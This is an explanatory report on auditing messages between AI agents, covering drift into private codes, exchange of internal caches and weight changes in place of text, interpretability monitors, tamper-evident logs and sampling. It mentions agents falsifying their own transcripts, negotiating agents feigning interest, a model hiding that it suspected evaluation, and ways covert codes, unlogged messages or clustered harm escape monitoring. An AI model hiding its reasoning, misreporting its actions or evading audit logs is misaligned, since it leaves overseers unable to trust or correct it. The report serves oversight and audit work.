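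A perfect code would score 1 bit and a meaningless one 0, so robot 12's signal is informative but unreliable.

Now suppose robot 7 has its own scanner and ignores robot 12. It drives through whenever the aisle is clear and takes a detour whenever the aisle is blocked. Because its action always matches the state of the aisle, the mutual information between the signal and robot 7's action is also 0.278 bits. In the log, robot 7 appears to respond to the signal.

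To find out whether the signal affects what robot 7 does, the auditor has to change the signal and keep everything else the same. Robot 7 takes the detour when the aisle is blocked and drives through when it is clear, whether the signal is A or B, so the signal has no effect despite the correlation in the log. Lowe and colleagues propose a measure based on this idea, the causal influence of communication, which compares the receiver's likely actions under each possible message in the same situation.

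They also showed that trained agents can send informative messages that the recipient does not use. Two agents played games in which both could see the pay-offs, which changed every round. Each could send a message before choosing an action. In the smallest games, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action averaged 0.202. When the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it, the original messages could not have been useful, but the figure was still 0.198.

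The correlation arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so the two tended to match. With separate networks, the figure fell to 0.028. In the causal test, changing the messages had virtually no effect in 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest.

Another option is to switch the channel off and see whether performance falls. Lowe and colleagues caution against relying on this, because a neural network may fail when its input looks unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Swapping one normal message for another is a fairer test. For both tests, the auditor needs a working copy of the receiver, and if a signal has delayed effects, the auditor has to follow the receiver's behaviour for longer than one step.

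### Drift away from ordinary language

Agents that begin with ordinary language can gradually depart from it when trained with rewards, which researchers call language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured it with two translation programs. The first turned a French sentence into English, and the second turned that English into German. The researchers trained both on human translations, then rewarded the first program only for how well its English helped the second produce the correct German.

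They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Where they tried several versions of a remedy, the table gives the range:

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second program learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
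| Extra reward for plausible English | 21.63–25.05 | 26.88–27.67 |
| Extra rewards for plausible English and for matching a picture | 23.65–26.24 | 27.82–28.08 |

Keeping the first program fixed prevented drift completely but lowered the German score by about two points, compared with letting both programs learn freely. The extra rewards restored most of the English and also improved the German, perhaps because they steered the first program away from a huge number of useless messages.

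Rewarding agents for plausible English does not ensure that their sentences carry their usual meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of an invented code in which "democracy is a political system" means "2 elephants and 1 lion". Such a code would be worse for an auditor than gibberish, which at least looks suspicious. To tie the words to their usual meaning, the researchers added the picture reward, for which a separate model checked whether the English message matched a photograph of the scene.

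In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tried a remedy that needs no such checks. They copied an agent, trained the copy on the task for a while, then trained the original to imitate the copy's output, and repeated the cycle. This reduced drift and improved task completion in a simple signalling game and a translation game.

These results are encouraging for operators, but both studies used tasks for which ordinary language already worked well, so they don't show whether readable messages would have drawbacks if agents had to solve problems that people can't.

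### Language models under reward in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent measurements concern a single model's reasoning, not messages between agents. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small language models on school maths. In some runs they rewarded only a correct final answer, and in others they had the model imitate worked solutions. They ran each method five times per model.

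Sullivan and Koller measured readability by cutting each written solution off at ten points and giving the fragments, without the question, to three other language models. A solution counted as more readable if these models were better at predicting the final answer of the model that wrote it. Llama's and Gemma's solutions were less readable after training on reward than after training by imitation, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

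They think this is because Qwen could already do much of the task. Most of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving its answer, whereas the other two models had to find new ways of solving the problems. This fits the results, but three models and one set of problems are not enough to settle it. The readers were small language models, so the experiment doesn't establish how much harder the solutions became for people to follow.

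Sullivan and Koller had separate runs of the same model read each other's solutions. For Llama and Gemma, the runs trained on reward were worse at interpreting each other's solutions than those trained by imitation, which suggests that each had changed in a different way. A model may therefore be poor at interpreting another model's messages even if both started from the same base model and were trained on the same problems.

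#### Whether readability must cost performance

Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. Their definition of drift covers the final answer as well as the reasoning. People sometimes make mistakes, so a model that never did would count as having drifted infinitely far from them, even if it reasoned in perfect English. The proof therefore need not contradict the translation experiments, where the remedies improved performance.

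They acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that a model that used typical human reasoning to solve problems people can't solve would have to be using the words in a new sense. That doesn't follow if the model reasons better in ordinary words. The theorem also gives no estimate of how much a limit would reduce reward, and they have not yet tested it.

There is some practical evidence that making models' reasoning more readable can reduce their performance. Sullivan and Koller cite a report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that penalizing this made the text more readable but reduced performance. They also cite a study in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning made the results considerably worse, so the passages were apparently useful to the models.

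#### Shorter messages between agents

Developers pay for each token (a word or word fragment), so they have a financial reason to shorten agents' messages. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports that OPTIMA, a method that trains groups of agents to be brief and clear, used up to 88.5 per cent fewer tokens on maths problems. That figure measures only length, so the shorter messages could be good summaries or a private code.

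Whether people can understand agents' messages probably depends partly on who the messages are meant for. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes models trained on simulated picture-identification games, with a penalty for longer messages. Over repeated games with people, the models communicated increasingly efficiently, using shorter messages that still worked for their human partners. A reward that depends only on another agent's success does not test whether people can understand the messages.

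Agents can also save tokens without being trained to. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) proposes a fixed rule under which agents pass on only the information that others need in order to act. With one coding agent, this cut the tokens used per solved task by 47 per cent. The rule doesn't reward agents for inventing a code, but it does leave their private reasoning out of the messages, and an auditor might want to keep that reasoning in a separate log.

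*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how agents' diplomatic messages change as the agents train together. An automated analysis produced hypotheses, including that the agents increasingly proposed explicit exchanges of favours, used treaty language and wrote in foreign languages. Most of these changes concern what the agents negotiated and how, and would leave the messages readable. Such an analysis could help an auditor decide what to look for, but the auditor would need to check each hypothesis against the messages.

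#### New codes without new training

Freezing a model after training doesn't rule out private codes. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that process images and text could develop efficient variants of language when prompted to, and that similar models could develop covert variants that outside observers found difficult to interpret. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), two different models built a shared protocol through changes to their prompts alone. The shorthand on OpenAI's message board could have arisen in a similar way during the agents' work, or it could have come from earlier training. An auditor would therefore need the agents' prompts and stored notes as well as their training history.

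One possible safeguard is to test agents' vocabulary regularly. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes presenting agents with the same events, certifying the terms they apply in the same way, and restricting important decisions to those terms. Later tests can show whether a term's meaning has changed. The procedure reduced disagreement by 72 to 96 per cent in simulations and by 51 per cent with fine-tuned language models. It checks only that the agents agree with each other, so an operator who wants readable logs should include people in the tests. Otherwise, two robots could pass by consistently using "clear" for an aisle that a person would call blocked.

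## Experiments in which language models pass internal states instead of text

The learned signals in the previous section were sequences of symbols, so an auditor could list them and look for patterns. Some researchers have let language models exchange numbers from inside their own networks instead of words. The models usually finish several times faster than when they write to each other. But a log of the exchange consists of millions of numbers, and it is hard to check whether a translation into words is accurate.

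### What a model discards when it writes

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer, using information from earlier tokens. Each revised list is called a hidden state. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, a hidden state has 1,024 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one of those tokens.

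That choice discards information. Suppose a planning agent has to name a dock and assigns a probability of 55 per cent to dock 3 and 45 per cent to dock 5. If it writes "3", the next agent cannot tell that 5 was almost as likely. The planner could add a sentence about the uncertainty, but it would have to generate that sentence one token at a time, and the receiver would have to process every token too.

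At each layer, the model also computes a key and a value for each token, which are two more lists of numbers. To process a new token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant, then uses their values. It stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A model that receives another's cache can continue almost as if it had processed the sender's text itself. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) therefore ranks caches as more informative than hidden states, which lack the keys needed to refer back to earlier tokens.

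### Cache-to-Cache

In *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), one model adds its understanding of a question to another's:

1. Both models process the same question, and each builds its own cache.
2. A small trained network, the fuser, takes a layer from each cache and calculates an adjustment.
3. Software adds the adjustment to the receiver's cache, but only at layers where training found that this helped.
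4. The receiver writes the answer.

Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 general examples and left both models unchanged. The models can differ in size and come from different developers, but each pair needs its own fuser.

For comparison, the sender also wrote a short analysis, which the receiver got as text. With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, three different senders and four multiple-choice tests, the fused caches gave average accuracies 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than text did and were 1.5 to 14.4 times faster. The largest speedup comes from a sender that often failed to follow its instructions and wrote far too much. Without it, the average speedup is about 2.5 times. In one test, the sender took 1.3 seconds to write 80 tokens, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds.

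The receiver's accuracy averaged 37.0 per cent alone, 46.4 per cent with a copy of itself as the sender, and 48.0 per cent with a different model as the sender. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on information from a different model.

### LatentMAS

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removed words from the agents' reasoning as well as from their messages. In one version of their system, LatentMAS, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

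1. The planner processes the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of choosing a word, it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input. It typically repeats this 40 to 80 times, and the researchers call the results "latent thoughts".
3. Software copies the planner's whole cache, including the question, the instructions and the latent thoughts, and places it in front of the critic's.
4. The critic and the refiner do the same in turn, and the solver writes the answer in words.

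A hidden state from the last layer doesn't resemble a normal input, so software first multiplies it by a fixed matrix calculated from the model's existing weights. The method needs no training, but all the agents must have layers of the same shape. In these experiments, they were copies of one model.

Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS was on average four times as fast as passing text and used 71 per cent fewer output tokens. In a second version, where three specialists work separately and a fourth agent combines their results, it was 4.3 times as fast and used 84 per cent fewer tokens. They report average accuracy gains over text of 2.8 per cent for the first version and 4.6 per cent for the second. But the gains in the individual results they list for the Qwen3 models average only about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so one extra correct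 answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

Requiring identical models limits where an operator could use this method, but newer work relaxes that requirement. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a way to share caches, without training, between models of different sizes if their caches have the same dimensions. The method in *J-Comm* (2026) allows hidden states of different lengths. An operator therefore can't assume that agents on different models are limited to exchanging text.

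### TFlow

Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Good Agentic Friends Do Not Just Give Verbal Advice*, propose a method, TFlow, in which the message temporarily changes the receiver's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training:

1. Two senders with different instructions each process the question once, without writing anything.
2. A trained generator converts their hidden states into small changes to 252 weight matrices in the receiver.
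3. Software combines the two senders' changes and applies them.
4. The receiver answers the question, and software then removes the changes.

The combined change to one matrix is:

**Δ*W* = (*α*/*r*) × ( *γ*₁*B*₁*A*₁ + *γ*₂*B*₂*A*₂ )**

Here *A* and *B* are narrow matrices that the generator produces for each sender, *γ* is the share of influence the generator gives that sender, and *α* sets the overall strength. The rank *r*, which is 4 in these experiments, is the length of the shorter side of *A* and *B*. A small *r* keeps the message small. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, *A* and *B* together contain 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

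Bao and colleagues trained the generator on 32,000 examples, which took about eight hours on one graphics processor. The generator works only for the receiver it was trained for. All three agents ran on Qwen3-4B. TFlow beat a single agent by 7 to 9 points but was less accurate than text messages on all five tests. Changing the single agent's weights in the same way for every question also helped it, so part of TFlow's advantage over a single agent may come from training and not from the senders. TFlow still beat this modified agent by 4.3 points on average.

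| | Cache-to-Cache | LatentMAS | TFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaches the receiver | Adjustments to its cache | The sender's whole cache | Temporary changes to its weights |
| What needs training | A fuser for each pair | Nothing | A generator for each receiver |
| Accuracy compared with text | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher (averages for three senders) | From 1.6 points lower to 5.4 higher, depending on the test | 1.3 to 9.8 points lower, depending on the test |
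| Speed compared with text | 1.5 to 14.4 times faster | 1.8 to 7.7 times faster | 2.3 to 4.6 times faster |
| Tokens compared with text | Sender writes none | 46 to 90% fewer | 72 to 83% fewer |

### Swapping the messages

The Cache-to-Cache test with a copied model suggests that a system can become more accurate without its agents telling each other anything useful. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by giving the receiver a cache that the sender had produced for a different question. Lowe and colleagues recommended the same kind of test, in which one normal message replaces another, for learned signals.

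In the first experiment, only the sender saw four pairs of invented words, and the receiver had to say which word was paired with a given one. With the right LatentMAS cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache about irrelevant word pairs, it got about 24 per cent right, roughly the same as guessing. When it received the cache for another question, about 64 per cent of its answers matched the answer to that question. A cache sent to the wrong agent could therefore mislead it badly, and the agent's written answer might show no sign of the mix-up.

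The results were very different on ordinary tests, where the receiver could solve the problem alone. On school maths, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68 per cent with either the right cache or the wrong one. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and test, Cheng and colleagues ruled out a benefit from the right cache as large as the 2.8 points LatentMAS was supposed to gain. So LatentMAS can transmit facts almost perfectly, but its scores on these tests are poor evidence that it did so in them.

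Cache-to-Cache did worse when only the sender had the facts. Cheng and colleagues tested one published pair of models and found that the receiver was right about 23 per cent of the time, whether it was given the correct cache or a wrong one. It was right 99.8 per cent of the time when it had the facts as text. Fu and colleagues had trained the fuser on questions that both models could see, but an agent in a fleet usually writes to another because it knows something the other doesn't, such as a spending limit.

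*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found a larger effect in LatentMAS. On competition maths, messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, and messages taken from a different problem still raised it by 8.3. On school maths, the right message raised the same model's accuracy by 5.2 points more than a wrong one did, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured a difference of 1.5 points. The two teams used different settings. Cheng and colleagues' estimate is more precise because they ran 500 problems five times, while Zhang and Emu used 60 competition problems and 100 school problems.

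### What a log would contain

A log of a LatentMAS exchange could contain the usual metadata, the model's version, the caches and the solver's final text. The keys and values take up most of the space. Suppose a model has 36 layers, each with a key and a value of 1,024 numbers per token, and stores each number in two bytes. One token then needs:

2 × 36 × 1,024 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

A message containing the cache for 160 tokens of question and instructions and 40 latent thoughts is about 29.5 megabytes. That is about 37,000 times the size of 200 tokens of English text, which take up roughly 800 bytes. If each of the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's package-store board had been a cache of this size, they would have filled about 2 terabytes.

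That would fit on one ordinary hard drive, so the size is inconvenient but manageable. Cheng and colleagues note that the sender's computation in LatentMAS is deterministic, so the same inputs produce the same cache. An operator could therefore store the prompts, the model and the exact software instead of the caches, and an investigator could rebuild a message later. TFlow removes the weight changes after each answer, so the operator would have to save them or keep everything needed to recreate them.

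Stored caches may also expose private information. *LCGuard* (2026) points to the risk that one agent's private inputs could still be recovered from its cache after several other agents have used it. Fu and colleagues suggest that exchanging caches could instead improve privacy, because no explicit text changes hands. In the motor example, however, a supplier's agent that sent its cache to the courier could also send the pricing rules contained in its instructions, whereas a text message would contain only what the agent wrote.

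Protecting a cache from alteration is easier than understanding it. A tamper-evident log works as well for numbers as for words, and *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark for detecting changes to a cache in transit between agents. But an auditor with a complete, unaltered record of internal states could still be unable to read it.

### Turning internal states back into words

Researchers have tried four main ways to make internal states readable. The simplest is a probe, a small program trained to predict one fact from a model's internal numbers. Zhang and Emu define a probe that predicts whether the sender's own answer was correct, but report no score for it. Even an accurate probe would predict only the fact it was trained on, so an auditor could use one to check for a known problem but not to find out what a message was about.

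Another approach is to translate the numbers into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained together. One puts an internal state into words, and the other tries to recreate the original numbers from that description alone. A closer match earns a higher reward.

This reward favours descriptions that preserve information, but not directly ones that people would interpret correctly, so the two models could in principle develop a private code, like the translation programs in the previous section. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. The descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did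 not say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods. This is useful evidence about a single model's states, but latent thoughts passed between agents may differ from the states that such a translator learned from. An operator would need to test the translator again on those thoughts.

Other tools pick out concepts instead of writing sentences. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe one that revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. They present the result as preliminary.

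The last option is to have the agents write text as well. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent produces a written response from the same context as its latent thoughts. The next agent receives only the latent thoughts. Zou and colleagues checked the written responses by hand for 100 school maths problems, using Qwen3-14B:

| | Final answer correct (80) | Final answer wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
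| Written response correct | 77 | 2 |
| Written response contained an error | 3 | 18 |

They conclude that the text is a reliable guide to what the agents passed on, but the table shows only that the text and the final answer tend to be right or wrong together. A confusing question could cause errors in both, even if the text described the latent thoughts badly. In a more persuasive example, a doll cost as much as three action figures, but the refiner's text wrongly added the price of a toy car. The solver, which never received that text, made the same mistake and answered $54 instead of $50. More matching errors like this would be much better evidence.

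The mode would also raise many false alarms in normal use. One in five answers in this sample was wrong, whereas LatentMAS with the same model normally gets about 95 per cent of these problems right. At that accuracy, if the percentages in the table held, a little under half of the written responses with errors would accompany a correct final answer.

Debug mode also has the same weakness as the proposed readable copy of Codex's encrypted instructions, because nothing guarantees that the text matches what the other agent received. If every agent has to write a full response, the operator loses much of the speed that LatentMAS was chosen for.

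#### Monitoring internal states

Tools that inspect internal states could also help developers catch unwanted behaviour as it happens, during training and use. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team describes an increasingly urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy such tools as monitors.

The team is concerned that more of a model's thinking may happen outside its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that inspect internal states could therefore be useful even if a fleet's agents exchange only text.

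### The price of keeping text

Zou and colleagues' results with Qwen3-8B make it possible to estimate what an operator gives up by keeping text:

| How agents reason | What they pass on | School maths | Medical exam | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 92.3% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Text | Cache | 90.1% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Latent thoughts | Text, last 128 tokens only | 85.5% | 65.9% | 66.4% |
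| Latent thoughts | Cache | 93.8% | 75.3% | 74.6% |

Using text instead of full LatentMAS lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 5.1 points and took two to three times as long. On the medical questions, the main drawback for the operator would be the extra time. A compromise in which agents reasoned in text but passed on caches was less accurate than using text throughout. Bao and colleagues suggest another compromise, combining weight changes with short text messages, but leave it to future work.

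The efficiency argument for passing internal states is strongest when agents exchange many messages and each delay matters. Even then, operators can save time while keeping messages in text. The fixed rule for shorter messages in *What Should Agents Say?* saved fewer tokens than TFlow or LatentMAS usually does, but a person can still read the messages.

The main argument for text is that it has already helped investigators. For example, Wijk and colleagues relied on agents' chains of thought to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Bao and colleagues concede that weight changes "may complicate debugging, attribution, and safety auditing". But developers can easily lose the evidence that written reasoning provides. Rewarding a model for harmless-looking reasoning may teach it to leave out its real plans, and adopting latent thoughts to save time removes the text altogether.

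Fluent text can be misleading about an agent's reasons or actions. Facebook's negotiating agents pretended to be interested in items they didn't want, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts. But an auditor who has the text of a message knows exactly what the receiver got, even if the sender was lying or the two agents share a private code. A translation of a cache doesn't provide this certainty, because it may omit the part that affected the receiver.

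Cache-to-Cache, LatentMAS and TFlow are research systems that their developers tested on open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The experiments don't show whether any company uses internal-state exchange in a product. A customer would struggle to tell, because the agents could exchange caches on the supplier's servers and still produce an ordinary written answer. An operator that needs readable records should ask its supplier whether the agents exchange anything other than text, and put the answer in the contract.

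## What mathematics says about logs, samples and restricted channels

A contract can require a supplier to keep readable records, but the operator still has to find out whether anyone has changed them and whether anything is missing. If a system meets the necessary assumptions, mathematics can be used to detect later changes to a log, calculate the chance that a sample of messages includes a harmful one, and put an upper limit on how much information a message can carry. It can't show from a log alone that the log is complete or true.

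### Hash chains and Merkle trees

In practice, nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash, or fingerprint. A hash chain uses this to tie each log entry to everything before it:

***C*ᵢ = *H*( *C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ )**

Here *X*ᵢ is the new entry, *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Suppose the log for pallet 4417 has four entries:

| Entry | Hash chain | Leaf of a Merkle tree |
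|---|---|---|
| *X*₁: order to take the pallet to dock 3 | *C*₁ = *H*(*X*₁) | *L*₁ = *H*(0 ‖ *X*₁) |
| *X*₂: robot 12 accepts the order | *C*₂ = *H*(*C*₁ ‖ *X*₂) | *L*₂ = *H*(0 ‖ *X*₂) |
| *X*₃: fleet control cancels the order | *C*₃ = *H*(*C*₂ ‖ *X*₃) | *L*₃ = *H*(0 ‖ *X*₃) |
| *X*₄: robot 12 reports that it has stopped | *C*₄ = *H*(*C*₃ ‖ *X*₄) | *L*₄ = *H*(0 ‖ *X*₄) |

If someone later deletes the cancellation, *C*₃ and *C*₄ change. An auditor who received the original *C*₄ will see that the log no longer matches it. The auditor needs this copy because whoever controls the log could edit an entry and recompute the rest of the chain.

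Checking a single entry against a chain is slow, because the auditor needs everything that came after it. A Merkle tree combines the fingerprints in pairs instead:

*P* = *H*(1 ‖ *L*₁ ‖ *L*₂)

*Q* = *H*(1 ‖ *L*₃ ‖ *L*₄)

***R* = *H*(1 ‖ *P* ‖ *Q*)**

To prove that the cancellation is in the log, the operator sends the auditor *X*₃, *L*₄ and *P*. The auditor computes *L*₃, then *Q*, then *R*, and compares the result with the *R* received earlier. For a log of four entries, the proof needs two hashes, plus one more each time the log doubles. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a version of this tree for a log of 80 million entries. Proving that an entry was present took about 3 kilobytes of data, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

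Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets an operator prove that today's log extends yesterday's. But an operator could keep two logs, each with valid hashes, and show one to the regulator and the other to the insurer, who would catch this only by comparing the root hashes they received. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log nobody examines gives no protection, however good its cryptography.

### What an intact log can leave out

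If robot 12 never logged a message, no hash depends on it and no link is broken. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a chain that has lost its newest entries also verifies. If *X*₄ disappears, *C*₁ to *C*₃ remain valid, and only an auditor who already had *C*₄ would notice.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better cryptography can't make up for messages missing from a log. Suppose every message an agent sends needs approval. In one possible history, the agent sends two approved messages and logs both. In another, it also sends an unapproved message but doesn't log it. The two logs are identical and their signatures are equally valid, so no rule based only on the log can correctly certify that every message had approval.

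The proof doesn't apply if an independent record, such as the log of a gateway that every message must pass through, would differ between the two histories. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash-chained log that an agent's software kept about itself flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all of them.

A hash chain also preserves false entries, such as a report of the wrong dock, just as it preserves true ones. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes a system that seals records of agents' runs, but concedes that anyone with the signing key could sign a false record that no later check would detect.

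*HANSARD* (2026) proposes to expose omissions with a separate running number for each channel, like the counter in VDA 5050. This works only on channels that pass through the recorder.

### Estimating what every log missed

When several incomplete records overlap, an auditor can estimate how many actions are in none of them. Biologists use the same idea, capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose a fleet's message logs contain 80 actions, and the final state of the warehouse confirms 48 of them, or 60 per cent. The final state also reveals six actions that the logs lack. If it reveals 60 per cent of those missing actions too, the logs lack ten in total, and four are in neither record:

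**actions in neither record ≈ (only in logs × only in final state) / in both = (32 × 6) / 48 = 4**

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this method by replaying agents' recorded sessions while shutting down the programs that relayed their logs. The estimate's 95 per cent interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical problems, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to just under 90 per cent. Without the record of the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because both message logs lost entries in the same outages.

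The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost more of the actions that the final state couldn't reveal. When that extra loss was a fifth, the interval contained the true value only 19 per cent of the time but was almost as narrow as before. An agent that hid the actions hardest to see would cause the same problem. The estimate therefore suits unreliable equipment better than dishonest agents.

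### PeerReview

An independent record is easier to get if machines keep evidence about each other. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system for networks whose machines belong to different organisations:

1. The sender adds each message to its own hash-chained log, and sends the message with a signed hash of the log.
2. The receiver logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own log. Each machine now has proof of what the other logged.
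3. Other machines, called witnesses, collect these signed hashes and request the full log. If a machine has edited its log or kept two versions, the hashes won't match.
4. The witnesses feed the logged inputs into a trusted copy of the machine's software and compare the outputs with those in the log.

The first part of the guarantee is that if a fault affects a correct machine through messages, every correct machine will eventually either have proof against a faulty machine involved or permanently suspect one. The second is that no correct machine will ever have proof against another correct machine or permanently suspect it.

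The most demanding assumption is that correct behaviour is deterministic, meaning the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs. The witnesses also need a trusted copy of the software. Messages between correct machines must eventually arrive, and nobody must be able to forge signatures or break the hash function. Each machine must either be correct or have at least one correct witness.

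In the motor example, PeerReview would give the courier signed proof of what company B sent. *Notarized Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to software agents by having each service sign a receipt for the calls it receives.

PeerReview can't verify information from outside the network. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. PeerReview also enforces only the software's rules, not their purpose. If B's software didn't require its agent to pass on spending limits, PeerReview wouldn't count omitting one as a fault.

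### Why language models are hard to replay

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero makes a model always pick the most probable word, but its answers can still vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

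The answers differed mainly because the server was also handling other people's requests. It processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is occasionally enough to change the most probable word. After Thinking Machines made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds to do what normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source program for running models.

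Like Audita's reruns, exact replay is therefore realistic mainly for operators that run their own models. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also reports that some leading models don't let users set the temperature.

The model is only part of the problem. Chawla and Koul (2026) note in *Chronicle* that agents use tools whose data changes and take many steps that a second run rarely repeats. If B's agent checks its stock again a week later, it may find a different number of motors and reasonably decide differently.

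Some systems avoid these problems by storing every response from the model and its tools. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a replay that is exact because it makes no new calls to the model. Such a replay helps an investigator reconstruct a run, but it doesn't test the model independently as PeerReview's witnesses would.

Even a perfect replay can show only that a particular model produced a message and that nobody altered it. If the model ignores a spending limit, a trusted copy given the same inputs will ignore it too, and the outputs will match. To establish that the model's decision was acceptable, the auditor needs a separate rule about what agents may do.

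### How much a sample can miss

People can't read all of a large fleet's traffic, so auditors often check a sample. If a share *p* of messages is harmful and the auditor picks *n* of them independently at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful message is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

Each message has a chance of 1 − *p* of being harmless, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* are. The table gives the results for one harmful message in 1,000, along with two less favourable cases:

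| Messages checked | Random messages, perfect reviewer | Random messages, reviewer misses half | Whole conversations, harmful messages clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 3% |

If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 37 per cent chance of containing no harmful ones. An auditor who finds nothing harmful in 3,000 random messages can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, provided that the reviewer misses nothing.

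If a reviewer recognises only a share *q* of harmful messages, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. The third column uses *q* = 0.5, and the auditor would then need 6,000 messages to restore a 95 per cent chance of detection. This assumes that every harmful message is equally likely to be recognised. If agents use a shorthand that the reviewer can't read, a larger sample won't help.

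Clustering matters because auditors usually have to read whole conversations to understand them. The last column assumes that each conversation has 100 messages and that one conversation in 1,000 is entirely harmful. The overall rate is unchanged, but 3,000 messages now give only 30 independent chances of finding harm. Picking single messages at random from the whole period would restore the 95 per cent chance of finding a harmful message, but reviewers would see each message without its context. Clustering in time causes a similar problem because a sample from a quiet week contains no evidence about an attack the week after.

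Sampling is better for estimating how common a problem is than for finding a particular message. If one message among the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's package-store board had started the attack, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including it.

The same formula can help an operator decide how many witnesses each machine needs in PeerReview. Suppose a tenth of 1,000 machines are faulty and each machine has three witnesses chosen at random. The chance that all three of a machine's witnesses are faulty is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The chance that at least one machine has only faulty witnesses is then 63 per cent. With six witnesses per machine, it falls to about 0.1 per cent.

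### How much a message can carry

An operator can also limit what agents are able to send. A field with *k* allowed values can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, because *b* bits can distinguish 2ᵇ possibilities. Suppose a short form has fields for the type of message (8 values), the robot (64), the dock (16) and the priority (4). Its capacity is:

**log₂ 8 + log₂ 64 + log₂ 16 + log₂ 4 = 3 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 15 bits**

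A paragraph of 500 characters, each from a set of 64, can carry at most 500 × 6 = 3,000 bits, 200 times as much as the form. Most combinations of characters are gibberish, so a paragraph of normal English carries much less, but still far more than the form.

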